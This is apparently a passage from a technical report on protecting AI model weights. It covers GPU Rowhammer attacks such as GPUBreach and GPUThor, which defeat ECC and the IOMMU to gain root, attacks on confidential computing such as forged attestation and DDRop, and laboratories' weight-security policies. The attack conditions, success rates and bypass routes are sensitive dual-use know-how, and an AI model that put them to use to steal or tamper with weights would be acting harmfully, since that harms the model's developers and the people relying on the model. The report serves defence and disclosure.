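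The committee that accepted the paper thought these experiments added little, noting in its review that the ability to read and write any GPU memory already implied that such attacks were possible. That is fair, but the weight copy and the key recovery also provide speeds and success rates, which a general argument cannot.

### Reaching the host with the IOMMU on

Unlike the other two attacks, GPUBreach worked with the host's IOMMU enabled. The IOMMU confines a GPU to areas of main memory that the driver has set aside for exchanging messages with it. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used numbers from the GPU without checking them. A GPU under the attacker's control could supply false numbers and cause the driver, which runs in the kernel, to write outside its own area. The researchers used this to gain root.

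The result depends on flaws in NVIDIA's software as well as on Rowhammer. The researchers confirmed the flaws in driver versions from 545 to 580. They also tested a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, but could not cause real bit flips on either, so they simulated them. The attacker must already know where the kernel keeps its data, which other known leaks can reveal. The attack also leaves the GPU unusable until someone resets it, so an alert operator might notice.

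| Attack | Cards on which bits flipped | State of the IOMMU | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, July 2025 | One RTX A6000: 8 flips in four banks | No bearing on the attack | Damage to another user's image models |
| GDDRHammer, April 2026 | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s: about 28 flips per card in six hours | Off | All GPU and host memory |
| GeForge, April 2026 | RTX 3060: 1,171 flips; RTX A6000: 202 | Off, to reach the host | All GPU and host memory; root |
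| GPUBreach, April 2026 | One RTX A6000 | On | All GPU memory; root on the host |

GPUBreach shows that a compromised program on a laboratory's GPU is a more serious threat than it had seemed. Page tables were supposed to keep such a program from reaching the weights, and the IOMMU was supposed to protect the host from a hostile GPU. On the A6000, the attacker got past both and gained the powers of a host operator.

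### The conditions the attacks need

GPUHammer, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach all assume that ECC is off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 cards, or the smaller A4000, with ECC off by default, but withheld their names to protect the providers' customers. GPUHammer also reports that Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers switch ECC off on rented GPUs. The assumption is therefore realistic for rented workstation cards, although two examples cannot show how common it is.

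The attacker must also already be able to run code on the GPU, but needs only an ordinary user's rights. That code might come from another customer on a shared card, or from a malicious package that the victim's own staff have installed. Before the attack, the attacker has to spend hours searching the card for bits that will flip, because each card has different weak cells. The 63 seconds that GDDRHammer took do not include this search.

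GPUBreach also needs NVIDIA's unified memory, which lets the CPU and GPU share a set of addresses. Most systems have it, but some ways of dividing a GPU among virtual machines turn it off, which makes the attack fail. Lin and colleagues list the attack as working when several users share a GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, and as "unknown" for hardware partitions and for CC mode.

### Disclosure and responses

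The Toronto team reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid a $600 bounty. The researchers mention no reply from Amazon or Microsoft. NVIDIA said it might update its 2025 notice, as BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* also reports. Hu and colleagues had contacted NVIDIA about GDDRHammer before submitting their paper, and the company again advised turning on ECC.

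Lin and colleagues suggest further changes to NVIDIA's driver, which could keep page tables permanently apart from users' data or place them unpredictably, and should check every number the GPU sends. NVIDIA could make these software changes for cards already in use. The researchers also propose adding a cryptographic tag to each page-table entry, so that the hardware would reject any entry that had changed. They say this would stop the attack completely, but it would probably require new hardware. Hu and colleagues also want stricter separation of page tables, and describe ECC as a stopgap.

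In June 2026 the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026) still said only that NVIDIA might update its guidance. NVIDIA issued new guidance in August, but in response to another attack, *GPUThor*, which flips enough bits at once to get past ECC. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for scientific research, passed the guidance on to its members, noting that ECC had been enough to prevent GPUHammer and GPUBreach.

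## Error correction fails on workstation GPUs, and the open case of HBM, August 2026

ECC stopped GPUHammer and GPUBreach because the flipped bits were so far apart that each protected block held only one, which the hardware could repair. In August 2026 the Toronto team behind both attacks published *GPUThor*, an attack that flips so many bits that two or three sometimes land in the same block. The team used it to take over a computer whose GPU had ECC switched on. All the cards the attack worked on have GDDR6 memory, but frontier models run mostly on HBM.

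### How an error-correcting code works

When the hardware writes a block of data, it also stores a few check bits computed from that data. When it reads the block back, it tests whether the data and check bits still agree. A small code with four data bits and four check bits shows how much this test can reveal.

Number the eight positions from 1 to 8 and put the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The hardware sets the other four bits so that each of these groups holds an even number of 1s:

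- Test 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Test 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Test 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.
- The overall test covers all eight positions.

The data 1011 is stored as 0110 0110. If one bit flips, the overall test fails, and the numbers of the other failed tests add up to the position of the wrong bit. For example, if the bit at position 5 flips, tests 1 and 4 also fail.

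| Flipped positions | Word read back | Numbered tests that fail | Overall test | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0110 0110 | None | Passes | Accepts the word |
| 5 | 0110 1110 | 1 and 4 | Fails | Flips position 5 back |
| 5 and 6 | 0110 1010 | 1 and 2 | Passes | Reports an error it cannot repair |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0111 1010 | 1, 2 and 4 | Fails | Flips position 7, which was correct |

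Two flips leave the overall count even, but some numbered tests still fail. The hardware can therefore detect that the word is wrong but cannot locate the flipped bits, because flips in positions 1 and 2 would fail the same tests as flips in positions 5 and 6.

The hardware can't distinguish three flips from one. In the last row, the failed tests add up to 7, so the hardware "corrects" position 7 and every test passes. The program receives 1100 instead of 1011 with no warning, which engineers call silent data corruption.

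NVIDIA does not publish the error-correcting code its GPUs use. The Toronto team inferred from the errors it caused that one check byte protects each 16 bytes of data. A code needs at least nine check bits to correct every single-bit error and detect every double-bit error in a block of that size. If the team's inference is right, NVIDIA's code has only eight and must miss some double-bit errors.

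### Thousands of times more flips

Earlier GPU attacks used decoy rows to evade target row refresh, and opened them about as often as the rows that caused the bit flips. Blacksmith showed on DDR4 in 2021 that opening the damaging rows more often than the decoys causes far more flips. This was hard to do on a GPU because GPUs merge repeated requests for the same data, which again evened out how often the rows were opened.

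The Toronto team worked out when this merging happens and found that target row refresh on these cards acts much less often than earlier researchers had assumed. According to CyberInsider (2026), GPUThor uses both findings to open the damaging rows about 110,000 times per refresh period, 6.6 times as often as earlier GPU attacks.

The researchers tested four workstation cards from Ampere, the NVIDIA generation before Hopper and Ada. They turned ECC off and attacked four banks on each card, spending 24 hours on each bank. They also ran their older GPUHammer method on the same cards for comparison.

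| Card | Memory | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Double flips in 16 bytes | Triple flips in 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 16 GB | 23 | 18,192 | about 73,000 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 20 GB | 19 | 18,756 | about 75,000 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 24 GB | 658 | 94,389 | about 378,000 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 48 GB | 22 | 57,247 | about 114,000 | 53 | 0 |

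The A5000's rate comes close to the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that Blacksmith reached on DDR4. The rates are extrapolated from four banks, which hold half a gigabyte on the A6000 and a quarter of a gigabyte on the other cards, and assume that the rest of the memory behaves the same way. The team also had only one card of each model, so it could not tell whether A5000s are generally more prone to bit flips or only this one was.

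The number of openings needed to flip a card's weakest cell is a poor guide to how vulnerable the card is. The A5000's weakest cell took 15,800 openings to flip, the most of the four cards, yet the A5000 had by far the most flips.

With ECC off, the greater number of flips makes the attack much faster. An attacker using GPUHammer's method needed about 22 hours on the A6000 to find a suitable bit and gain control of the host. GPUThor did both in 1.1 minutes on the same card, and in 0.6 to 1.2 minutes across the four cards. An operator can therefore no longer count on noticing an attacker during a long search.

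### With ECC switched on

The 387 double flips and two triple flips in the table all come from tests with ECC off. The researchers counted flips that fell within the same 16 neighbouring bytes, which only estimates what ECC would have faced. Their later tests suggested that each 32 bytes of data has two check bytes, each protecting 16 bytes that are not all next to each other.

The researchers could test ECC itself only on the A6000, which they owned. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on, so they could not have followed NVIDIA's 2025 advice to do so.

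In August, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported that hammering one bank for a day with ECC on caused 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. The September version of the paper covers four banks and reports 94 uncorrectable errors and still only one silent corruption, or about one uncorrectable error an hour instead of one every two hours.

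An uncorrectable error on these cards stops every program on the GPU and leaves it unusable until someone resets it. Using a published estimate that a cloud provider takes about 20 minutes to recover a machine, the researchers calculated that an attacker could keep the A6000 out of service for about five and a half hours a day. They expect an A5000 to fail every 20 minutes. The A6000 also replaces the damaged row with a spare after each error. Each bank has eight spares, and within 18 hours the card had used up one bank's supply and flagged itself as defective.

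Stopping the GPU does not prevent an attacker from using the corrupted data, because the driver takes up to ten milliseconds to stop the programs, which can still read and use the data until then. If the error is in a page table, the attacker's program briefly has access to memory it should not reach.

The team gained root on the host in two ways with ECC on:

- The silent corruption let the attack continue without a crash, and it succeeded even with the IOMMU on. The team got around the IOMMU with the method from GPUBreach, which relies on flaws in NVIDIA's driver.
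- Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 fell in places that were useful for altering a page table. Ten milliseconds was too short for the GPUBreach method, so this attack worked only with the IOMMU off. The attacker kept root access after the GPU had crashed.

Finding suitable cells took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes. The researchers assumed that no one else was using the GPU. They did not show that one customer could do the same to another sharing the GPU when ECC is on, although an uncorrectable error would stop the other customer's programs.

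GPUThor did not attempt to copy a model, but the silent corruption gave the attacker the same access to all GPU memory that GPUBreach had used to read out weights. Ten milliseconds is much less useful for theft, because at GPUBreach's speed the attacker could copy only about two megabytes and would have to use root access on the host to get the rest.

Only one silent corruption turned up in four banks, though one is enough for an attacker. If the other 380 banks are similar, an A6000 would have around a hundred such places, but an estimate based on a single event could be wrong by a large factor.

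### Conflicting press accounts

The GPUThor paper reports root access on all four cards with ECC off, but only on the A6000 with ECC on. Two articles misreported this. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) said that the attack gave root on all four cards with ECC on. An article from the security company Kaspersky, also called *GPUThor*, said that the researchers had not managed to run code of their choice at all.

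The Next Web also attributes the 387 double flips to tests with ECC on, and warns that silent corruption could leave a wrong weight that nobody will find. This warning is too pessimistic for a finished model, because an operator can check its weights against the original file. The worry is more reasonable during training, when the weights change at every step and there is no original, although later training might correct the error.

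### What NVIDIA and the researchers advise

The team told NVIDIA about the attack on 29 April 2026, and also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon. NVIDIA published a new security notice on 21 August. According to OSG, it no longer presents ECC as sufficient and recommends several measures together:

- turning on ECC wherever the GPU supports it;
- turning on the IOMMU and checking that it works;
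- using data-centre products where security matters more;
- watching for memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows;
- reviewing who shares a GPU with whom.

NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block the route to the host or "substantially limit" it. The A6000 results support this for attacks that use uncorrectable errors, but not for the silent corruption, which got past the IOMMU because of the driver flaws. An operator who relies on the IOMMU therefore also needs a driver without those flaws, and OSG does not mention in its summary whether NVIDIA has fixed them. OSG adds that a driver update alone would not fully solve the problem, since the fault is in the memory.

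The researchers go further on sharing, recommending that customers who don't trust each other not use the same GPU. They also recommend that operators restrict untrusted programs and monitor error counts. Monitoring is limited because a silent corruption does not cause the card to replace a row, and the counter of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand. An ordinary user can also read this counter, so an attacker can use it to detect when a bit has flipped.

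For new hardware, the paper suggests stronger codes that repair several wrong bits, per-row activation counting as in the newer DDR5 standard, and cryptographic checks on data in memory. Each would take up storage or bandwidth, as ECC already does. The team planned to release its attack code on 15 November, according to The Next Web, so operators should assume that others can now repeat the results on the four cards.

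### HBM on the test bench

Rowhammer can flip bits in HBM. *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on one stack of HBM2, in which the error rate varied by up to 79 percent between channels, the independent sections of the stack. The chip also had Rowhammer defences that its maker had not disclosed.

In their larger study of six HBM2 stacks, Olgun and Osseiran caused flips in every row they tested. The most vulnerable row needed 14,531 openings of each neighbour, which took 1.3 of the 32 milliseconds between refreshes. That threshold is in the same range as that of the weakest cells on the four GDDR6 cards, although the Toronto team counted openings on only one side of the row. HBM2 cells are therefore not inherently much sturdier than the ones GPUThor attacked.

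In the worst row, 247 of 8,192 bits flipped (about 3 percent). Olgun and Osseiran judge that this is probably enough for practical attacks, including taking control of a system. They also measured RowPress and found that holding rows open for 35 microseconds, the longest the HBM2 standard allows, reduced the number of openings needed to flip bits by a factor of about 220 on average.

The tests provide much less evidence about whether a program on a GPU could do this. Olgun and Osseiran controlled the memory directly from their test boards, and they turned off refresh, ECC and the known defences in the chip to measure the cells without interference. In a separate experiment they found a way past the hidden defence in one stack, but they still controlled the memory directly. A program on a working GPU has to go through NVIDIA's memory controller, with refresh and the other protections running.

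Two later studies tested HBM2 along with a much larger number of DDR4 chips. *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) measured how a row's threshold changes over time in 160 DDR4 chips and four HBM2 chips from Samsung. If a row's threshold varies, one failed attempt to flip its bits is weaker evidence that the row is safe. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) studied a different fault, in which opening a row disturbs cells that share its column wires, far beyond the neighbouring rows. In four HBM2 chips, this fault caused between 1.6 and 2.4 times as many flips as ordinary leakage did. But the researchers left the memory unrefreshed for one to four seconds, at least 30 times the normal interval, so the result is a warning about future chips, not a danger to GPUs in use.

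### HBM in working GPUs

The Toronto team has not flipped a bit in the HBM of a working GPU. Lin and colleagues' GPUHammer failed on an A100 in 2025, and GPUThor failed on an A30, a server card whose memory the GPUThor paper lists as HBM2. According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA calls that memory HBM2e, a slightly later version.

The A30 result is better evidence than the A100 result because GPUThor is a far stronger attack, but the A30 test covered only one gigabyte of memory on one GPU model. GPUThor also failed on the A10, L4 and L40 server cards, the RTX 4090, a laptop RTX 3080, and NVIDIA's Ada workstation cards. All of these use graphics memory, so HBM is not the only kind of memory on which the attack failed. The researchers think the cards may have a different version of target row refresh, which would require a more elaborate attack, or their memory may not be vulnerable, but they could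 not tell which from their tests.

The history of the A6000 is a reason for caution. In July 2025 the team knew of eight bit flips on that card, and ECC would have corrected them all. Thirteen months later, with no change to the hardware, it had found more than 57,000 flips and a way to bypass ECC.

The team has not caused any bit flip on an A100, although some accounts suggest that server GPUs are already vulnerable. The Next Web cites a report that the takeover could still work on the A100. The paper raises this possibility because of the limits of ECC. The A100 and later server GPUs can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which makes it harder to crash other customers' work. But their ECC is in principle no stronger than the A6000's, so a suitable triple flip on an A100 could also go unnoticed.

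NVIDIA's notices also leave open whether Rowhammer works on HBM. The July 2025 notice covers products as far back as Volta, which came out in 2017, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, and includes GPUs with HBM. Recommending ECC for them is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that bits flip on them. The failed attacks give some support to NVIDIA's newer advice to choose data-centre products, but they were not tried on any of its current flagship GPUs.

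The H100 uses HBM3, the B200 uses HBM3e and Vera Rubin uses HBM4. GPUHammer, GPUThor and the bench studies by Olgun's group tested none of them. The Next Web reports that GPUThor found no flips in GDDR7, the memory in the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, but GPUThor did not test GDDR7. The HBM2 results may not apply to newer memory, because smaller cells have generally been easier to disturb but newer chips also have more built-in protection.

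GPUThor argues that several bit flips in one block could still defeat the error correction built into HBM3 and GDDR7 chips, because Phoenix succeeded against similar protection in DDR5. This is an argument by analogy, and the codes and surrounding defences differ. Correction inside the chip also makes errors less visible from outside, so an operator who follows NVIDIA's advice to watch error counts might see fewer signs of an attempted attack on an H100 than on an A6000.

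## Do confidential-computing modes withstand these attacks?

Nobody has published an attack that steals weights from a GPU running in confidential computing (CC) mode. CC mode blocks the easiest routes to the weights, but researchers have not tried some of the harder ones on a GPU that supports it. How well it protects the weights depends on the attacker's access, especially on whether one attacker both controls the host's software and can physically handle the server.

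### Attackers and outcomes

The ratings in the table apply to NVIDIA's CC mode combined with the Intel or AMD processor it depends on. "Stopped" means the design blocks the attack and no published work has bypassed that protection. "Not stopped" means researchers have bypassed the protection on real hardware. "Out of scope" means the vendor does not promise to defend against the attack, and "untested" means nobody has published an attempt. The co-tenant and the person with brief physical access each have two rows because the rating depends on their circumstances.

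| Attacker | Theft of weights | Tampering with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant: another customer | Stopped on the GPU, which belongs to one confidential machine | Stopped on the GPU, for the same reason |
| Co-tenant: a hostile program inside the confidential machine | Untested; Lin and colleagues list CC mode as "Unknown" for GPUBreach | Untested; NVIDIA describes no check that would catch flipped bits, apart from ECC |
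| Host operator, using software only | Stopped in normal use by encryption and the GPU's firewall; not stopped if the CPU has an unpatched flaw | Stopped in normal use by the firewall and by tags on transferred data; same exception |
| Brief physical access, without control of the host | Stopped on the PCIe link by encryption | Stopped on the PCIe link by tags |
| Brief physical access and control of the host | Not stopped: forged attestation, and plaintext from a TDX machine; out of scope for Intel and AMD | Not stopped in the CPU's memory; untested in the GPU's |
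| Someone who opens the GPU package | Out of scope for NVIDIA; HBM holds plaintext | Out of scope for NVIDIA |

### Another customer on the same server

In the modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, a confidential virtual machine gets one or more whole GPUs, and only the driver inside that machine can use them. This prevents another customer from running a program on the same GPU, which GPUHammer's attacker did. It also prevents leaks between partitions of a shared GPU, because the GPU isn't partitioned.

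Customers on one server may still share its main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) put an attacker and a victim on separate GPUs that reached main memory through the same memory controller, so the attacker's reads of its own data slowed down while the victim was moving a lot of data. The length of each slowdown showed how long a language model had spent on an answer, and the attacker's estimates of answer length had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths. With some models, the attacker could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5 percent (guessing would score 50).

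The attack failed on about a third of newly started victim programs. It also works only against models that keep writing to main memory while generating output. A production serving system with bursty traffic leaked too little information to be useful.

None of this reveals weights. Two cooperating programs could use the same effect to pass data between GPUs at 20 bits per second, which is fast enough to send a 256-bit key in 13 seconds but would take nearly 13,000 years to send a terabyte. The sender would have to be a hostile program already inside the victim's machine. Song and colleagues crossed the boundaries between processes, containers and user accounts, which are weaker than the one around a confidential virtual machine. But CC mode alone would probably not prevent the leak, because encryption hides what memory contains, not how long a read takes.

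Turning off the IOMMU removed the signal, but that would be a poor fix because NVIDIA recommends the IOMMU as a defence against Rowhammer. Putting customers on separate memory controllers almost removed the signal while keeping the IOMMU on. A laboratory whose model fills whole servers has no other customers on them to worry about.

### A hostile program inside the machine

CC mode isolates the virtual machine from the outside but does not protect it from its own software. A malicious package in the serving software would already be running inside the virtual machine. If it gained administrator rights there, it could read the weights the way the serving software does, without attacking memory. If it had only an ordinary user's rights, the GPU's page tables would restrict its access, but GPUBreach corrupted those tables.

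Lin and colleagues list GPUBreach's applicability in CC mode as "Unknown." The attack needs unified memory, which remains available in CC mode. The researchers could not have tested the attack in CC mode on their own card, an A6000, because it lacks that mode.

The entry leaves open whether Rowhammer can flip bits in any GPU that has CC mode, and whether CC mode would prevent a takeover if bits did flip. No published study has tried Rowhammer on an H100, a B200 or an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. The GPU's firewall probably wouldn't prevent the flips, because it blocks requests for protected data, and Rowhammer disturbs a row electrically without requesting anything from it. A program inside the confidential machine is also already behind the firewall.

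On the A6000, GPUBreach took over the host after compromising the GPU. CC mode might limit the spread from GPU to host. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that TDX and SEV-SNP let a GPU access only the pages that the virtual machine has marked as shared, which is meant to keep a malicious GPU out of the virtual machine's private memory. Nobody has tested this restriction with a GPU taken over through Rowhammer. Even if it worked, it would not protect the weights already on the GPU.

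### Whether anything would catch a flipped bit

The tags and counters that NVIDIA's white paper describes protect data only on its way to or from the GPU, and attestation covers only the firmware. The white paper describes no cryptographic check on the weights once they are in GPU memory.

The remaining defense is ECC, which *GPUThor* bypassed on the A6000. Academics have designed stronger protections for other AI chips. Gu and colleagues cite TNPU, a 2022 design for a neural processing unit that protects the integrity of its memory.

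Encrypting GPU memory, as the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition does, would not by itself prevent bit flips from damaging a model. With the kind of block encryption that server CPUs use, one flipped bit turns a whole 16-byte block into noise when the processor decrypts it. In an FP16 model, that block holds eight weights. Half of all random 16-bit patterns represent numbers with a magnitude of 2 or more, far larger than an ordinary weight, so at least one of the eight would almost certainly be badly wrong. Encryption would prevent the attacker from choosing how the weights change, which matters a great deal for attacks like PrisonBreak that need particular changes.

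Even in CC mode, then, an operator who wants to detect changed weights has to compare them with the originals.

### A host operator with software alone

The GPU's firewall and encrypted link have held up well. Gu and colleagues found leaks of command metadata but no way for a hostile host to read the weights.

CPU protections have a worse record. Gu and colleagues cite twelve publications from 2022 to 2026 on security flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX, and note that such flaws need prompt firmware and microcode updates. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed another, called Fabricked. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, the attack uses only software and exploits how AMD's server processors route memory traffic during startup. It worked every time, giving a malicious host full read and write access to a protected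 virtual machine's memory and letting it forge attestation reports.

StackWarp, an attack from the CISPA research centre in Germany, affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. It lets an attacker run code inside a confidential virtual machine, according to SecurityWeek's *New 'StackWarp' Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors*.

Flaws like these also expose weights on the GPU, because the virtual machine handles the weights first and controls the GPU. The "stopped" entry in the host operator's row therefore depends on the last processor update, and a laboratory can't know about flaws that nobody has disclosed.

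Some leaks will remain even on an updated processor. *TDXRay* describes a tool that lets the host trace which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses, down to a single cache line, and *SNPeek* describes a similar one for SEV-SNP. AMD classes the techniques in both as already known and documented, and those in *TDXRay* as out of scope. The tools show which addresses a program uses but not the values stored there. Serving software reads weights in the same order whatever their values, so the tools reveal little about the weights. A program that handles an encryption key is more exposed if the addresses it uses depend on the key.

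### Hands on the server

A technician who can open the server but has no control over its software gains little. A device on the PCIe link would record encrypted data. TEE.fail and DDRop required control of the host's software as well as physical access.

An attacker with both powers can do much more. In TDX's default mode, DDRop gave its researchers a confidential machine's memory in plaintext. It replayed old data and remapped memory without the processor detecting it, although Asad and Grunseid had written a month earlier that the hardware in such systems detects tampering by "replay, corruption, or remapping". Nobody has shown that an attacker can get from a broken confidential machine to the weights on the GPU it controls.

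An attacker with a forged attestation report can steal weights without attacking a GPU, if the laboratory's key service accepts the report and releases the decryption key. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's checks with the help of a forged CPU report, but did not try this on a laboratory's weights.

An operator who forged a machine's measurement, as DDRop did, could also serve an altered model to customers who had checked the attestation report.

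The table lists these attacks as "not stopped", even though Intel and AMD exclude them from their threat models, because a customer needs to know whether the combined system withstands them.

NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the GPU package, from the threats its confidential-computing mode protects against, and nobody has published a theft of weights from HBM by this method. NVIDIA's encryption of the RTX PRO 6000's graphics memory suggests that encrypting HBM may be more practical than Jain and colleagues believe, although HBM moves much more data per second. Scrambling the weights' layout, as CloakLM does, would make weights copied with a probe harder to use.

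### Whether to rely on it

The case for CC mode is that little protects the weights without it. On an ordinary server, anyone who administers the host can copy them, deterred only by company policy and the fear of being caught. CC mode limits this to people who can exploit an unpatched flaw, or who control the host and can also get a device into the server. Schneier describes enclaves as separating the company that runs a chip, the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data, so a dishonest employee at the cloud company should not be able to steal the weights alone.

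CC mode also complements a locked data centre, because its encryption can stop a remote intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, which guards can't do. It slows workloads only slightly when the software is well configured.

The critics answer that customers buy this protection against the operator, the one party likely to have both powers. Chuang and colleagues advise in their poster that "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud", which gives up much of what the technology was supposed to provide. The protection can also fail without warning, because a forged attestation report looks the same as a genuine one. A laboratory that trusted a forged report might send its weights somewhere it would otherwise have avoided, and end up worse off than without attestation. Jain and colleagues add that every machine and accelerator handling the model must belong to the protected group, since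 a single one outside it breaks the protection.

Defenders and critics of CC mode can both accept all of the published experiments and still disagree, because they mean different things by "the operator". Defenders mean a single employee of a large company, against whom CC mode is a real obstacle, while critics mean the company acting as a whole.

They also disagree about whether attestation can replace trust in the building or only add to it. The evidence supports the critics' view that attestation is not enough on its own. Since TEE.fail, a valid attestation report from an Intel processor no longer proves that the machine is protected, and it never showed where the machine was. A laboratory should turn on CC mode, but only use data centres it would trust without it.

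### Remedies and their costs

Adding integrity and freshness checks to main memory would stop DDRop, but would require new processors. Storing eight bytes of checking data for every 64 bytes of data would take an eighth of the memory, and checking freshness would slow reads. TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode is available now and prevents attackers from tampering with another customer's data, but not from forging measurements.

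GPU memory might take less overhead to protect, because weights don't change while a model is in service. An old copy of a weight is identical to the current one, so the hardware would need tags but not counters to detect stale data. At eight bytes for every 64, the tags would still take 10 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. Tagging only the page tables would take far less memory, because with two-megabyte pages and 16 bytes per entry, the entries for 80 gigabytes fit in less than a megabyte. Those tags should stop GPUBreach, but they would not detect a flipped bit in the weights themselves.

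Separating page tables from users' data needs only a change to NVIDIA's driver. Lin and colleagues think an attacker could in theory still disturb a page table by making the hardware read other tables next to it, but that this is harder on a GPU because its memory responds slowly. They also suggest limiting small memory pages. Their attack would then need 16 to 256 times as much memory, more than most GPUs with under 100 gigabytes could supply. However, the limit could make access to data shared between the CPU and GPU up to 256 times slower. This might barely affect serving software that loads its weights once, but it would badly slow programs that constantly move data between the two.

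The driver could also treat messages from the GPU as untrusted. Lin and colleagues propose copying each message into a separate buffer and checking every number before use. This requires an extra copy and a good deal of engineering. These checks will matter more if direct encrypted access comes into use, because a compromised GPU could then reach a confidential machine's private memory.

Forged attestation needs a different remedy, which is evidence of where a machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes researchers who advise against "allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes". A laboratory that keeps a list of approved processors could also record which GPU belongs in which server, because every NVIDIA GPU has its own identity. That would catch an attestation report borrowed from a GPU that isn't on the list. The extra work is mostly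 administrative, since the list has to change whenever a part fails, but somebody also has to vouch for the building that houses the servers.

The most expensive remedy is for the laboratory to own the servers and the building. It then no longer has to trust the cloud company, but its own staff, tampering during delivery and court orders remain risks. This also takes a lot of time, and few laboratories could move all their work out of rented data centres.

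A laboratory could compromise by renting whole servers that it controls, as NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal allows. The provider keeps physical access but should lose control of the host's software, and TEE.fail and DDRop each needed both. Someone with physical access can try to replace the software, so the laboratory would still have to check the firmware each time the server starts and find out who has opened the case.

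## Weight-security rules and laboratory practice, 2025 and 2026

Frontier laboratories wrote most of the weight-security rules they follow. These rules focus on who might steal the weights and don't specify which part of a machine the thief would attack. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have added requirements, and a group of security engineers has drafted a much stricter standard for SL5. That draft gives the most detail on how an AI accelerator should protect its memory.

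### The ASL-3 standard of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one of the sets of safeguards it applied to models according to their capabilities. ASL-3 includes measures to prevent misuse and measures to secure model weights. Anthropic said the security measures were meant to protect weights "against non-state threat actors".

In its announcement, Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls, many of them good practices that other companies already followed. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. A less common control, which Anthropic called preliminary, limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights.

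The security standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covered attacks by hacktivists, criminal groups, the company's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded attacks by states that target Anthropic specifically and by "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have access to the systems that process weights or can request it.

Excluding those insiders matters a good deal for attacks on memory, because the people who run the machines are best placed to switch off ECC, load a hostile program or let somebody open a server. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies to a technician at a cloud company, since the list of insiders covers Anthropic's own employees. Such a technician may have physical access to the hardware, which is half of what the interposer attacks need, without having permission to see the weights.

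### The revision of 2026

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic describes such promises as if-then commitments, under which a more capable model would require stricter protection against weight theft, among other measures.

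Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released on 24 February 2026, changed this. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the world could become less safe.

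Anthropic recommends much stronger weight security than it promises for itself. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing novel chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For its own models of the first kind, it plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For the second, it plans research projects on extreme security, comprehensive logs of its AI development and regular published reports. It does not promise to reach SL4, the lowest level at which RAND requires confidential computing.

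The recommendation for automated research covers far more attackers than ASL-3 did. It includes the most capable states and insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive. It also treats tampering with weights as seriously as stealing them. Unusually, developers and governments bound by the same credible safety rules would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights.

The main text of the policy does not mention memory attacks, side channels or confidential computing. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's Risk Reports, promised every three to six months, to learn what it does in these areas. The first, from February 2026, has a section on Anthropic's notable security controls. Anthropic can redact the public versions. It has to arrange an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the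 redactions are significant.

### What Anthropic has been building

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap contains more concrete plans. In February 2026 the company listed several possible projects on extreme security, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). One was a study of whether it could adopt confidential computing "during the entire lifecycle of model R&D". Another was a trial in which staff would work with models only through software interfaces and never handle the raw weights. By April it had chosen two other projects: a small research environment run under extreme security, and a way to prove which weights produced an answer.

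In May Anthropic delayed the first project to concentrate on ordinary hardening. It had also become sceptical that networks isolated from the outside were feasible within one to two years. By October it was more positive. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolated ones soon. Most of the effort had gone into measuring how much productivity was lost, and it had not concentrated on physical security to match.

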